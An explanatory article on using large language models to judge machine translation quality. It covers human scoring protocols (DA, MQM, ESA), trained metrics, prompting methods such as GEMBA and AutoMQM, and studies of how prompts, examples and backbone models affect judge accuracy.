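# Large language models as judges of translation quality

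## What is being judged, and how do human annotators score it?

Machine translation is the translation of text from one language into another by computer. The most trusted way to measure its quality is still to have people read and rate the output. Since 2023 researchers have also given this task to large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM judge receives a source text, a translation and written instructions, and returns a score or a list of errors, much as a professional annotator would. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the yearly campaign run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where human annotators rate translations submitted by research groups and companies.

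The source is the text in its original language. A reference is a human translation of the source, which evaluators keep for comparison. Annotators score one segment at a time, usually a sentence or a short passage, though recent campaigns have used segments of several paragraphs. A system is whatever produced the translations, which can be a translation engine, a language model, or a human translator entered alongside the machines. Its system-level score is normally the average of its segment scores.

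Quality has two classic components. Adequacy is the degree to which the translation keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency is the degree to which it reads as good text in the target language. The two can come apart, as in this invented notice on a German shop door:

- Source: *Die Apotheke schließt heute ausnahmsweise um halb sechs.*
- Reference: *Today only, the pharmacy closes at half past five.*
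- Translation: *The pharmacy close today by way of exception at half past six.*

German *halb sechs* means 5:30, so the translation gives the wrong closing time. This is an adequacy error, and a reader can't detect it from the English alone. "Close" (for "closes") and the stilted "by way of exception" are fluency errors, which any English speaker would notice without knowing German.

### Automatic scores: from word overlap to trained metrics

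For two decades the usual automatic score was a count of shared words. BLEU measures what share of the translation's word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. chrF makes a similar comparison using sequences of characters. Both are transparent and take little compute, but a sentence has many correct translations and the reference is only one of them. If capitals and punctuation are ignored, six of the twelve words in the flawed pharmacy notice also occur in the reference, including the run "at half past". A correct alternative, "As an exception, the chemist's shuts at 5.30 p.m. today", shares only three of its ten words and no run of two, so it scores lower on overlap than the notice with the wrong closing time. BLEU was still the most widely used metric in the field when *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the options.

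Trained metrics replace the count with a prediction. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known family. An encoder, a neural network that has learned from text in many languages, turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors (lists of numbers). A pooling layer condenses these into one vector per text, and a further network maps the vectors to a quality score (*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, 2020). Developers train the whole system on translations that people have rated, adjusting it until its scores come close to the human ratings. Google's MetricX follows the same principle. For its 2025 version, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), took Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, replaced its text generation with a component that outputs a single number, and trained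 it on a decade of WMT ratings. Some trained metrics need a reference, while reference-free metrics use only the source and the translation, a task also called quality estimation.

Trained metrics agree with expert annotators more often than BLEU and chrF do, at least when comparing systems. On the WMT data of 2022, BLEU put 70.8% of system pairs in the same order as the experts and chrF 73.4%, against 83.9% for COMET-22 and 85.0% for the largest MetricX, according to *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023). In the 2025 campaign, however, chrF and two other simple reference-based baselines outperformed the trained metrics on single segments, which surprised the organisers (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

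Trained metrics are more accurate than BLEU but less transparent. With BLEU, anyone can list the matching words. COMET gives a developer a figure such as 0.72 without showing which words are wrong or how badly, and its network is too complex to inspect for reasons. Such a score can rank two systems, but it doesn't show a translator what to correct or give a sceptic any evidence to check. Guerreiro and colleagues built xCOMET in response. It outputs a sentence score and a label for each piece of a word in the translation (fine, minor error, major error or critical error). Neighbouring pieces with an error label merge into an error span, the stretch of text marked as wrong, and the counts of these errors feed back into the final score. The labels and the arithmetic both come from a protocol for human annotators, as do the prompts for LLM judges. Three such protocols are relevant here.

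### Direct assessment

Direct assessment (DA) is the simplest of these scoring methods. The annotator reads the translation, compares it with the source or a reference, and sets a slider between 0 (completely inadequate) and 100 (perfect). The annotator chooses the score directly, without listing errors or applying a formula.

WMT's first campaign, in 2006, collected separate five-point ratings for adequacy and fluency. From 2008 annotators instead ranked competing translations against one another, which took less effort and produced better agreement. Direct assessment (DA) became the official method in 2017, with the emphasis on adequacy. Earlier studies had found that annotators were more consistent when using a continuous scale, and that fluency ratings largely tracked adequacy ratings. Since 2022 the DA slider has been labelled with descriptions of the quality levels.

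People use such a slider differently, so WMT also publishes standardised scores, calculated by subtracting the annotator's average from each rating and dividing by that annotator's standard deviation. If a strict annotator with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 gives a translation 60, the standardised score is −2. A rating of 75 from a lenient annotator with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 7.5 also becomes −2. Standardising removes differences in strictness but not random variation, so organisers have to collect many ratings per system to average it out. There is also some evidence that DA ratings favour fluency, so a translation that reads smoothly but gets the hour wrong can still score fairly well.

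### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a catalogue of translation errors that users adapt to their purpose. It grew out of two European Union research projects between 2012 and 2018. WMT uses the version from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). *Experts, Errors, and Context* argues that anyone who scores a translation has already implicitly identified its errors, so annotators might as well write them down. Others can then calculate a score from the recorded errors, using whatever weights suit their purpose.

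In this version professional translators read each segment within its document, with the source beside it. They highlight every error, up to a maximum of five per segment, and give each one a category and a severity. The main categories are:

- accuracy, which covers mistranslation, omission, addition and text left in the source language;
- fluency, which covers grammar, spelling, punctuation, register and inconsistency;
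- terminology;
- style, for wording that is awkward;
- locale convention, for the format of dates, names, currencies and the like.

An error's severity is independent of its category. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error causes no loss of meaning, but a reader would notice it. A neutral mark records the annotator's preference and doesn't affect the score. When a segment is so garbled that its errors can't be separated, the annotator marks all of it as a single "non-translation".

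The score is a weighted sum, with these weights:

| Severity | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | All others | 5 |
| Minor | Fluency/punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | All others | 1 |
| Neutral | All | 0 |

A segment scores between 0 (no errors) and 25 (non-translation, or five major errors), and scores from multiple annotators are averaged. The MQM standard recommends a weight of 10 for major errors, but Freitag and colleagues chose 5 after trying values from 1 to 10 and resampling their data under each, because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell them apart. Minor punctuation errors, such as the wrong style of quotation mark, score 0.1 because they don't change the meaning and software can fix them. A missing comma that does change the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", counts as a major error and scores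 5. Freitag and colleagues also dropped the "critical" severity found in many MQM schemes, since the line between critical and major depends too much on what the text is for. xCOMET retains it, with a weight of 10.

These weights were still in use in 2025, when *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) applied them to major and minor errors with a slightly longer list of categories. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) treats MQM as the current state of the art in human evaluation. The sign of the score varies between publications, which can confuse readers. Many print the penalty as a negative number, so that a higher score is better.

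### Error Span Annotation

Annotators need training in MQM's error catalogue, and for many languages such people are hard to find or do not exist. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a lighter protocol, ESA, which keeps the highlighting and the two severities but drops the categories and the weighted sum. After marking the errors, the annotator sets a slider from 0 to 100, as in DA, with the marked errors still in view.

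Dropping the error categories saves time and lets translators and bilingual speakers without MQM training do the annotation. A separate problem with the weighted sum is that the penalty grows with the length of the segment. A segment with two major errors scores −10, but if the same source and translation were repeated within the segment, it would score −20, although the translation would be no worse. This mattered little when segments were single sentences. Since WMT moved to longer passages, MQM penalties can exceed the old limit of 25, and Juraska and colleagues had to remove that limit from MetricX. The sum also counts a single mistake twice when it shows up in two places, as when the wrong German verb brings the wrong auxiliary with it. The annotator marks two spans and the formula penalizes both, whereas a person scoring with a slider can treat them as one mistake.

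The slider has four labelled points. At 0, nearly all the information is lost; at 33, some meaning survives but significant parts are missing; at 66, most of the meaning is there, with perhaps a few grammar mistakes; at 100, meaning and grammar are perfect. A short tutorial shows new annotators how to use the scale, using a German sentence about a dog that ran outside. "The dog walked outside" has one minor error and should get 80, "The dog stayed inside" has one major error and should get 20, and a translation that leaves out the dog should get 5.

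Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English to German translations from 13 systems, counting a human translator as one. The ESA ranking agreed with WMT's own MQM annotation on 94.9% of the 78 system pairs. A fresh round of MQM annotation had the same level of agreement, and DA did clearly worse. The test covered only one language pair and fairly recent systems, so it supports the protocol less strongly than its later popularity might suggest. ESA annotators both mark errors and give a score, and the error weights that best reproduced their scores were 4.8 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. This is close to the ratio Freitag and colleagues had chosen on other grounds.

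ESA does not sort errors into categories, so developers cannot tell whether a system has trouble with terminology or grammar unless someone classifies the marked errors afterwards. WMT still used ESA for 14 of 16 language pairs in its 2025 campaign. Annotators used MQM for the other two, Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean.

### The pharmacy notice under each protocol

An MQM annotator would mark the flawed translation like this:

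| Error span | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "half past six" | Accuracy/mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "close" | Fluency/grammar | Minor | 1 |
| "by way of exception" | Style/awkward | Minor | 1 |

The penalty is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, or −7 when penalties are written as negative numbers. The wrong hour is a major error because a customer who trusts it will arrive to find the door locked. If one of the minor errors had been a misplaced comma, the total would have been 6.1. The human translations from English into German that Freitag and colleagues evaluated averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 points per segment, and the best machine system averaged 2.02. xCOMET converts such a penalty into a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting it from 25 and dividing the result by 25, which gives 18/25 = 0.72.

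Under ESA, the annotator highlights the same three spans as one major and two minor errors, without naming categories, and then chooses a score that no rule fixes. The translation keeps most of the notice but loses its most useful fact, so 45 would be a reasonable choice, between "some" and "most" of the meaning. Under DA, the annotator chooses a score on the slider without marking errors. Someone who catches the wrong hour might also choose 45, while someone who reads quickly and notices mainly the clumsy English might choose 70. The DA and ESA scores are illustrative, whereas the 7 is calculated from the marked errors.

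### Why judging passed to language models

All three protocols need human annotators, who are slower and more expensive than the systems they rate. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable MQM ranking needs about 950 segment ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. New translation models now appear every month, and Juraska and colleagues call regular human evaluation at that pace infeasible.

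Human ratings are also limited in the languages they cover. Public WMT data up to 2023 contain DA ratings for nearly 50 language pairs, but as of the 2024 campaign, MQM annotations were available for only seven. Trained metrics only partly ease the shortage because they learn from these same ratings. A general language model needs no ratings to start. Kocmi and Federmann reasoned that a model able to translate might also be able to tell a good translation from a bad one. To test this, they gave GPT models the source, the translation and a 0 to 100 scale running from "no meaning preserved" to "perfect meaning and grammar", in wording adapted from the instructions for human annotators.

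## How is a language model made to score a translation or mark its errors?

Kocmi and Federmann released GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment) in February 2023. It requires no training. A program fills a template with the names of the two languages, the source segment, the translation and, if there is one, the reference. It sends this prompt to the model and reads a score from the reply. Later methods differ mainly in what they have the model write before they obtain a score.

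### A single number: GEMBA

GEMBA has four variants. GEMBA-DA uses the 0 to 100 scale of direct assessment and describes only its two ends. GEMBA-SQM also describes two points in between, for translations that keep some or most of the meaning. GEMBA-stars uses one to five stars, and GEMBA-classes offers five labels, which the program converts to 0 to 4. Each variant has a version with a reference and one without. All are zero-shot prompts, meaning they include no worked examples.

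Filled in for the pharmacy notice, the GEMBA-DA prompt with a reference has these parts:

- an instruction to score the translation from German to English against the human reference on the 0 to 100 scale;
- the German source, *Die Apotheke schließt heute ausnahmsweise um halb sechs*;
- the human reference, *Today only, the pharmacy closes at half past five*;
- the translation, *The pharmacy close today by way of exception at half past six*;
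- the word "Score:", which the model continues.

The model might output "60" (an invented figure). The score comes with no explanation, so a reader can't tell whether the model lowered it for the wrong hour or only for the clumsy English. If the prompt includes the reference, the model can compare the two closing times. Otherwise, it can detect the error only if it interprets *halb sechs* correctly.

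The model scores each segment in isolation, and most of the remaining work is extracting the scores from its replies. Some GPT models added an explanation after the score, so the program kept only the first number. Two stars could come back as "2", "two", a pair of asterisks or a word in the target language. If a reply contained no usable score, Kocmi and Federmann raised the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and took the first valid answer. For most combinations of model and prompt, this affected fewer than 1% of about 107,000 segments. In *When LLMs Struggle*, Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues (2025) used small open models and a prompt that describes five bands of the scale in detail. They excluded replies without a score from the analysis, so the models weren't all tested on the same segments.

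The scores also cluster on a few values. When given a reference translation, GPT-4 scored 53% of segments at 95, and 83% at 90, 95 or 100. Two translations of the same sentence therefore often tie. Averages over a whole test set can still separate systems, because better systems get high scores more often.

Kocmi and Federmann tried nine GPT models. GPT-2 and Ada, an early GPT-3 model, gave no meaningful answers; one of Ada's replies was "This sentence does not have a score." Babbage and Curie, the next larger models, replied in roughly the right form, but their scores were close to random guesses. Only GPT-3.5 and larger models worked, and GPT-4 worked best. With GEMBA-DA, it ordered 89.8% of system pairs as the experts had. That size threshold no longer holds. In *TQLite*, Jawade and Wolfe (2026) ran a later GEMBA prompt on the same WMT data, and an open Gemma 3 model with only 4 billion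 parameters reached 84.7%. However, those data had been public for years and may have been part of the model's training.

### A list of errors: error-analysis prompting, AutoMQM and GEMBA-MQM

A month after GEMBA, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a prompt that makes the model find errors before it scores the translation. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Here the steps are the major and minor errors in the translation. Two later papers describe the last step differently. According to *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023), the model lists the errors and then gives the score itself. According to *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026), the model counts the errors in a separate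 query, which adds to the cost of every segment.

Fernandes and colleagues had the model list errors instead of giving a score. Their method, AutoMQM, gives the model the source, the translation and optionally a reference, and asks for the span, severity and category of each error. A program then adds up the penalties, with roughly the same weights as for a human MQM annotator. The prompt must also contain several translations that professionals have annotated, because without them the replies were uninformative or hard to parse. Fernandes and colleagues drew these examples from different score ranges and rejected sets that lacked a balance of major and minor errors or a variety of categories. The need for annotated examples limited AutoMQM to languages with human MQM data, and the researchers could test it on only two pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. Google's PaLM-2 models,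 which they used as judges, found more than half of the words in major errors.

*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) puts the same three annotated translations into every prompt to show the model what an annotation looks like, though they may not include the language pair being judged. Kocmi and Federmann wanted the method to be usable for any language pair, but expected examples matched to the language or subject to work better. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) reprints parts of the set with an explanation added to each error. In one example the German translation omits the phrase "the account holder", and in another the Czech for "in Vienna" appears twice.

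The rest of the prompt casts the model as an annotator of translation quality. It presents the source and the translation, lists the MQM categories and defines three severities. There is no reference, and there is no request for a score. For the pharmacy notice, an ideal reply would look like this (again an illustration):

- Critical: no error
- Major: accuracy/mistranslation, "half past six"
- Minor: fluency/grammar, "close"; style/awkward, "by way of exception"

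A critical error subtracts 25 points, and major and minor errors subtract the same as in WMT's MQM, so the penalty is again 7. But the prompt defines severity differently from WMT's guidelines for human annotators. A critical error prevents the reader from understanding the text, a major one disrupts the flow, and a minor one does neither. The wrong hour is easy to read, so the definitions, taken literally, make it a minor error despite its consequences for the customer. A cautious model might instead call it critical.

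AutoMQM has its own definitions. "Major" covers all actual translation or grammatical errors, and "minor" covers small imperfections and purely subjective opinions, which a human MQM annotator could mark as neutral at no cost. The same three errors therefore lead to quite different penalties:

| Definitions applied | "half past six" | "close" | "by way of exception" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
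| WMT's human MQM | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| AutoMQM | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| GEMBA-MQM, hour marked minor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GEMBA-MQM, hour marked critical | 25 | 1 | 1 | 27 |

Error categories can also mislead a model. An early version of GEMBA-MQM included MQM's "locale convention" category, and GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned it 32% of all the errors it found in 15 languages. One was the word "euros" in a correct translation of a Czech admission price, perhaps because the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro. When Kocmi and Federmann deleted the category, the model moved about half of these errors to other categories and stopped marking the rest.

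### Reading and filtering the list

The program has to parse the error list before it can compute a penalty. In the tests by Jawade and Wolfe, about 10% of GPT-4's GEMBA-MQM replies had a formatting fault, such as a missing severity level or an error without a proper span, compared with 85% of replies from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Small changes to the parser substantially raised or lowered the judge's measured agreement with experts, even though the replies stayed the same. A difference between the published results of two judges may therefore come from their parsers.

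Models sometimes list errors that don't exist. Guttmann and colleagues delete any error whose quoted span doesn't occur in the translation, and if a model lists the same error under several severities, they keep only the most severe one. On Czech to German translations, these two rules removed 50.4% of the errors listed by an open Qwen3 model, but only 6.9% of those listed by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Omitted words have no span in the translation, so the prompt also requests the matching phrase in the source.

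String matching can't show whether a correctly quoted span is really an error. *MQM-APE* (2024) tests this by adding two steps to GEMBA-MQM. A post-editing step corrects each error that GEMBA-MQM lists, and a verification step compares the translation before and after the correction. The method drops an error if correcting it doesn't improve the translation, and calculates the score from the errors that remain. In the pharmacy notice, changing "six" to "five" would clearly help. Replacing "by way of exception" might not be judged an improvement, in which case the penalty would fall from 7 to 6.

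The language model does all three jobs, so the method takes a lot of computation. The filter also can't add errors that the model missed. If the model thinks *halb sechs* (half past five) means half past six, it won't list that mistranslation as an error. Guttmann and colleagues used less computation by asking for the score, the errors, a correction for each and a fully corrected translation in a single prompt. They tried discarding errors whose corrections didn't appear in the corrected translation, but this helped little, so they left the step out.

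### Errors first, then a score: GEMBA-ESA

GEMBA-ESA gives the model the task of a human ESA annotator, and the number that counts is the overall score that the model chooses.

WMT used GEMBA-ESA in its 2025 campaign to help decide which translation systems to send to human annotators. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, ran it without references on 30 language pairs, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A as judges. The prompt states the target language explicitly, because a reference-free method can give fluent text in the wrong language too high a score. Each judge scored passages of about 100 words without seeing the rest of the document, and the organisers averaged these scores for each system.

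The two judges use the scale differently. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations from English to Czech, Command A gave an average score of 83.8 and GPT-4.1 gave 91.5. The organisers therefore rescaled each judge's results before combining them with those of up to three trained metrics. They subtracted the median score of all systems from each system's score, then divided the result by the distance between the best system's score and the 25th percentile, which keeps a few very poor systems from stretching the scale. They averaged the rescaled values to produce a preliminary ranking. The campaign treats human ratings as final, but for systems that no human annotator rated, the preliminary ranking was also the official result.

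Guttmann and colleagues also describe a second version of GEMBA-MQM, which the 2025 campaign tested as a metric. It includes the whole document in the prompt and combines the scores of ten separate runs, because a language model can mark different errors each time. This requires ten times as many model calls.

### Why the score should come from the list

When a model returns both a list of errors and a score, the score may not match the list. Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in *MITRA-Swarm* while testing a system that translates classical Sanskrit verse. Their judge, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, gave each error a category, a severity, a quoted span and an explanation, and also gave an overall score. The researchers recalculated the score from the list, using fixed penalties of 25, 5 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge's score differed from the recalculated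 one on 96.4% of items, and the average gap was 16.37 points. On a smaller sample, adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced these figures to 79.3% and 8.46 points.

These gaps are large compared with the differences the judge was supposed to detect. The full translation system beat the simple baseline by 0.63 points. In the pharmacy example, the three errors would give a score of 93, but a model could list them and still write 70. A language model produces the final number the same way it produces the rest of its text, by predicting likely words, and no step forces it to calculate that number from the errors.

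A program that calculates the score from the listed errors applies the same weights to every segment. Readers can trace each lost point to a span, and researchers who prefer other weights can apply them later without running the judge again. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore report only recalculated scores. They call this a departure from the published GEMBA-MQM, but Kocmi and Federmann's published prompt asks only for errors, not an overall score, so that score also has to be calculated from the list.

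The finding comes from one small model on one unusual kind of text, and it compares two outputs of the same judge, so it doesn't show whether the stated or the recalculated score is closer to an expert's. A stated score could reflect something that the error list leaves out, and ESA lets human annotators depart from the sum for this reason. But if a model departs from the sum, nobody can see why. For a judge that follows MQM, the recalculated score is the safer one to report, with the stated score kept as a check. Recalculation doesn't fix problems with the list. A missed error still adds no penalty, and longer passages still collect larger penalties unless the program divides by length, as Jawade and Wolfe's does.

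### Models trained to judge in words

All the judges described so far are general models that follow a prompt. Other researchers train a model to judge translations but have it answer in words, which puts it between an LLM judge and a trained metric such as COMET.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, trained such a model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. They took WMT's MQM ratings from 2020 for English to German and Chinese to English and formed about 60,000 pairs of translations of the same source, leaving out ties. For each pair, the model writes an analysis of accuracy, fluency and completeness, then scores each translation from 0 to 100. If it puts the pair in the wrong order, it gets no reward. If the order is right, the reward is

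*r* = 1 − *βψ*,

where *ψ* measures how far the two scores are from the human ones and *β* sets how much that distance matters. Without this second part, a model that scored two translations 100 and 99 would earn full reward even if the human scores were 100 and 0. Misses of up to 5 points cost little, since human ratings are noisy themselves. Before scaling, a miss of 3 points counts as 0.9 and a miss of 20 as 17.5. Once trained, the model can judge one translation at a time.

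The reward depends on the scores alone, so nothing in the training directly checks whether the written analysis is right. Tan and colleagues tried adding a penalty for poor explanations, but it made little difference. In their own example, Remedy-R's analysis misses a mistranslation. The English source describes buying fewer things that are more expensive, but the German translation has *weniger teure Dinge*, which most readers would take as "less expensive things", nearly the opposite. The analysis catches two other mistranslations in the sentence and gives it 65.

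For TQLite, Jawade and Wolfe of Netflix used distillation, which means training a small model to imitate larger ones. A jury of large reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, marked the errors in translations from a pool of 3 million source and translation pairs. The researchers kept only the pairs for which all of the jury's error lists produced the same penalty, about 99,000 in all. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, merged annotations that described the same error in slightly different words. The researchers then fine-tuned small Gemma 3 models to reproduce the merged lists.

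Training raised the share of system pairs that the 12-billion-parameter model put in the experts' order from 78.1% to 85.0%, with a smaller gain on single segments. The result for the 4-billion-parameter model is unclear. Its score falls from 86.5% to 82.5% in the main comparison, but elsewhere *TQLite* reports only 76.3% for the untrained model with what appears to be the same prompt. In a test with 20,000 training examples, keeping only cases of full agreement worked better than adding cases on which the jury disagreed. But jurors probably agree most easily when a translation has no errors or obvious ones, so this filter leaves the small model with fewer difficult cases. The model also learns any mistake that the whole jury shares, since full agreement makes the mistake look like reliable data.

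## Which design choices change how well a judge works?

Published judges usually differ in their instructions, worked examples and backbone (the language model that runs the prompt) at once, so comparing two judges rarely shows which choice made the difference. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested these choices one at a time. The researchers, nearly all at the technology company Yandex, took 300 English passages from the WMT campaigns of 2024 and 2025, each with two Russian translations. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in each translation under RATE, a protocol with five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The researchers used two of the three annotations as the gold standard, scored every judge against each and averaged the results. They settled each choice before testing the next, so they didn't try every combination.

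### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the judge's error spans that match one of the expert's. Recall is the share of the expert's spans that the judge found. Suppose an expert marks "half past six", "close" and "by way of exception" in the pharmacy notice, while a judge marks "six", "close", "pharmacy" and "today". Popov and colleagues count two spans as a match if they share at least one character, so "six" matches the wrong hour. Two of the judge's four spans are right, which gives a precision of 50%. The judge found two of the expert's three errors, so recall is 67%. F1 combines the two figures:

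F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 57%.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a judge can't raise it much by marking nearly everything or only the most obvious error. It measures only where the errors are, so a judge that labels "half past six" a style error gets the same credit as one that labels it a mistranslation.

A rule that counts one shared character as a match is generous to judges that mark long stretches of text. When Popov and colleagues instead gave credit in proportion to the overlap, precision fell by 14 to 20 points for three strong judges, but by less than 6 for a human expert. The judges often find the right place but mark too much text around it.

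The study also tests ranking by measuring how often a judge and the experts prefer the same one of two translations of a passage. Unless noted otherwise, the ranking figures below use the MQM penalty. With 300 pairs, a gap of three percentage points is only nine pairs, so small differences in ranking mean little.

### Instructions

With GPT-5.2 as the backbone, the choice of prompt alone moved F1 from 27.0 to 39.3 (all figures in %):

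| Prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 19.9 | 42.1 | 27.0 | 60.7 |
| Adapted from human MQM guidelines | 22.2 | 53.8 | 31.4 | 63.0 |
| Adapted from human ESA guidelines | 26.3 | 54.5 | 35.5 | 59.3 |
| RATE, brief | 26.5 | 48.3 | 34.2 | 59.7 |
| RATE, full definitions | 23.9 | 44.7 | 31.2 | 58.3 |
| RATE, full definitions with short examples | 30.9 | 53.8 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

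More detail in the prompt didn't always help. Full definitions of the error categories did worse than a brief task description until the researchers added a short example of an error span. The benefit of adding the example may be specific to GPT-5.2. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the brief version had the highest F1 of the three RATE prompts, although all three beat the prompts based on other protocols. The best prompt for finding errors was also the worst in the table at ranking, so a better error list doesn't guarantee a better choice between two translations.

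The gold annotations follow RATE too, which gives the RATE prompts an advantage. Popov and colleagues therefore tested the brief RATE prompt on older WMT data with MQM annotations. It beat the prompt adapted from MQM's guidelines, with an F1 of 38.9 against 36.2 for English to German and 47.7 against 39.3 for Chinese to English. But on three language pairs with ESA annotations, the prompt adapted from ESA's guidelines scored higher, by 2.4 points for Czech to German and by less for the other two. Some of the gain on the Russian data therefore probably comes from giving the judge the same definition of an error as the annotators.

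Judges that return only a score are also sensitive to wording. Leiter and Eger (2024), in *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation*, combined task descriptions, output formats and basic prompts into more than 720 templates and ran them on open models without fine-tuning. Seemingly minor changes to the wording or output format altered how the resulting metrics behaved. Jawade and Wolfe changed only the output format, requesting JSON, a strict data format that is easier for programs to read, instead of free text. The share of system pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as the experts fell from 85.9% to 82.5% for GPT-4o and from 81.4% to 77.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

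### Worked examples

Adding poorly annotated examples to a prompt can make a judge less accurate. Popov and colleagues started from the best prompt in the table and added annotated translations from three sources. Examples from WMT's 2025 ESA campaign lowered average F1 from 39.3 to 37.0, while examples from a single expert left it almost unchanged at 38.8. Only examples that several linguists had discussed until they agreed consistently improved results. The researchers attribute the drop with WMT examples to noise in the annotations. Another likely reason is that WMT's annotators mark far fewer errors than the RATE linguists do, so a model that imitates them stops listing errors too early.

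The number of examples mattered much less. Going from one to eight hardly changed the average, though results with a single example varied more between random draws. Two examples were enough when the researchers chose them to cover about 85% of the error categories and severity levels. These two raised F1 from 39.3 to 44.8, while three and four examples did slightly worse. The same step raised F1 from 37.5 to 47.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 30.7 to 41.1 for Gemini 3 Flash, so this finding is better supported than the one about detailed instructions.

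Good examples also made long definitions unnecessary. With the two examples, the brief RATE prompt reached 45.7, just above both longer versions. GEMBA-MQM also improved, but only to 34.7. Popov and colleagues call the brief prompt with two examples ORBIT-SC, where "SC" stands for "single call".

ORBIT-SC's English to Russian examples worked as well for judging English to German as examples in that language pair (39.2 against 39.1), and better for Chinese to English (50.0 against 48.4). Kocmi and Federmann had expected examples in the language pair under evaluation to work better than a fixed set. How carefully examples are annotated seems to matter more than their language, at least among these widely used languages.

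On the ESA data, the examples lowered F1. For English to Italian, they raised recall from 51.0 to 60.1, but precision fell from 14.2 to 11.6 and F1 from 22.2 to 19.4. ESA annotators mark few errors, so a judge that finds more of them also marks more spans that match no annotation. Some of those spans may be real errors that the annotator didn't mark, but F1 counts them as false alarms.

### The backbone

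Popov and colleagues then ran ORBIT-SC on a dozen models, including these (figures in %):

| Backbone | Recall | Precision | F1 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.4 | 49.9 | 45.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.9 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 68.0 |
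| Grok-4 | 50.4 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.8 | 17.4 | 24.6 | 53.0 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 find the most errors, while the Gemini models raise fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 is barely more precise than GPT-5.4 overall, but 68.3% of the errors it labels major match a major error in the gold annotation, compared with 63.5% for GPT-5.4. Unlike the other GPT models, GPT-5.2 finds fewer errors than Claude and is more precise.

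The four best models are within 1.4 points of each other on F1 for finding errors, but their scores for ranking translations differ by up to 13.7 points. GPT-4.1 is nearly as good as GPT-5.4 at finding errors but clearly worse at choosing between translations. A team that wants a list of errors for a human editor to check would therefore choose a different underlying model from a team that wants to pick the better of two translation systems.

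DeepSeek-V3.2 judges translations poorly because it marks about 12 errors in each one, while an expert marks about 5. Jawade and Wolfe saw the same problem in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and changing the prompt didn't fix it.

### Reasoning

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 produce a long chain of thought without being asked, and some let the user set how much effort goes into it. Tests of whether this helps a judge have had mixed results.

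The most favourable results for reasoning models come from Jawade and Wolfe, who used the 2022 WMT data. With the same prompt, OpenAI's o3 put 92.3% of system pairs in the experts' order, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. o3 kept most of that advantage at low reasoning effort, reaching 91.6%. High effort raised o1 from 85.0% to 86.1% but lowered o4-mini from 89.1% to 88.0%. On single segments, all three reasoning models did very slightly worse at high effort.

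Reasoning may also help a judge find errors. In tests by Popov and colleagues, the open model Kimi K2 had a recall of 22.0%, and its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, reached 40.9%. The two versions also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

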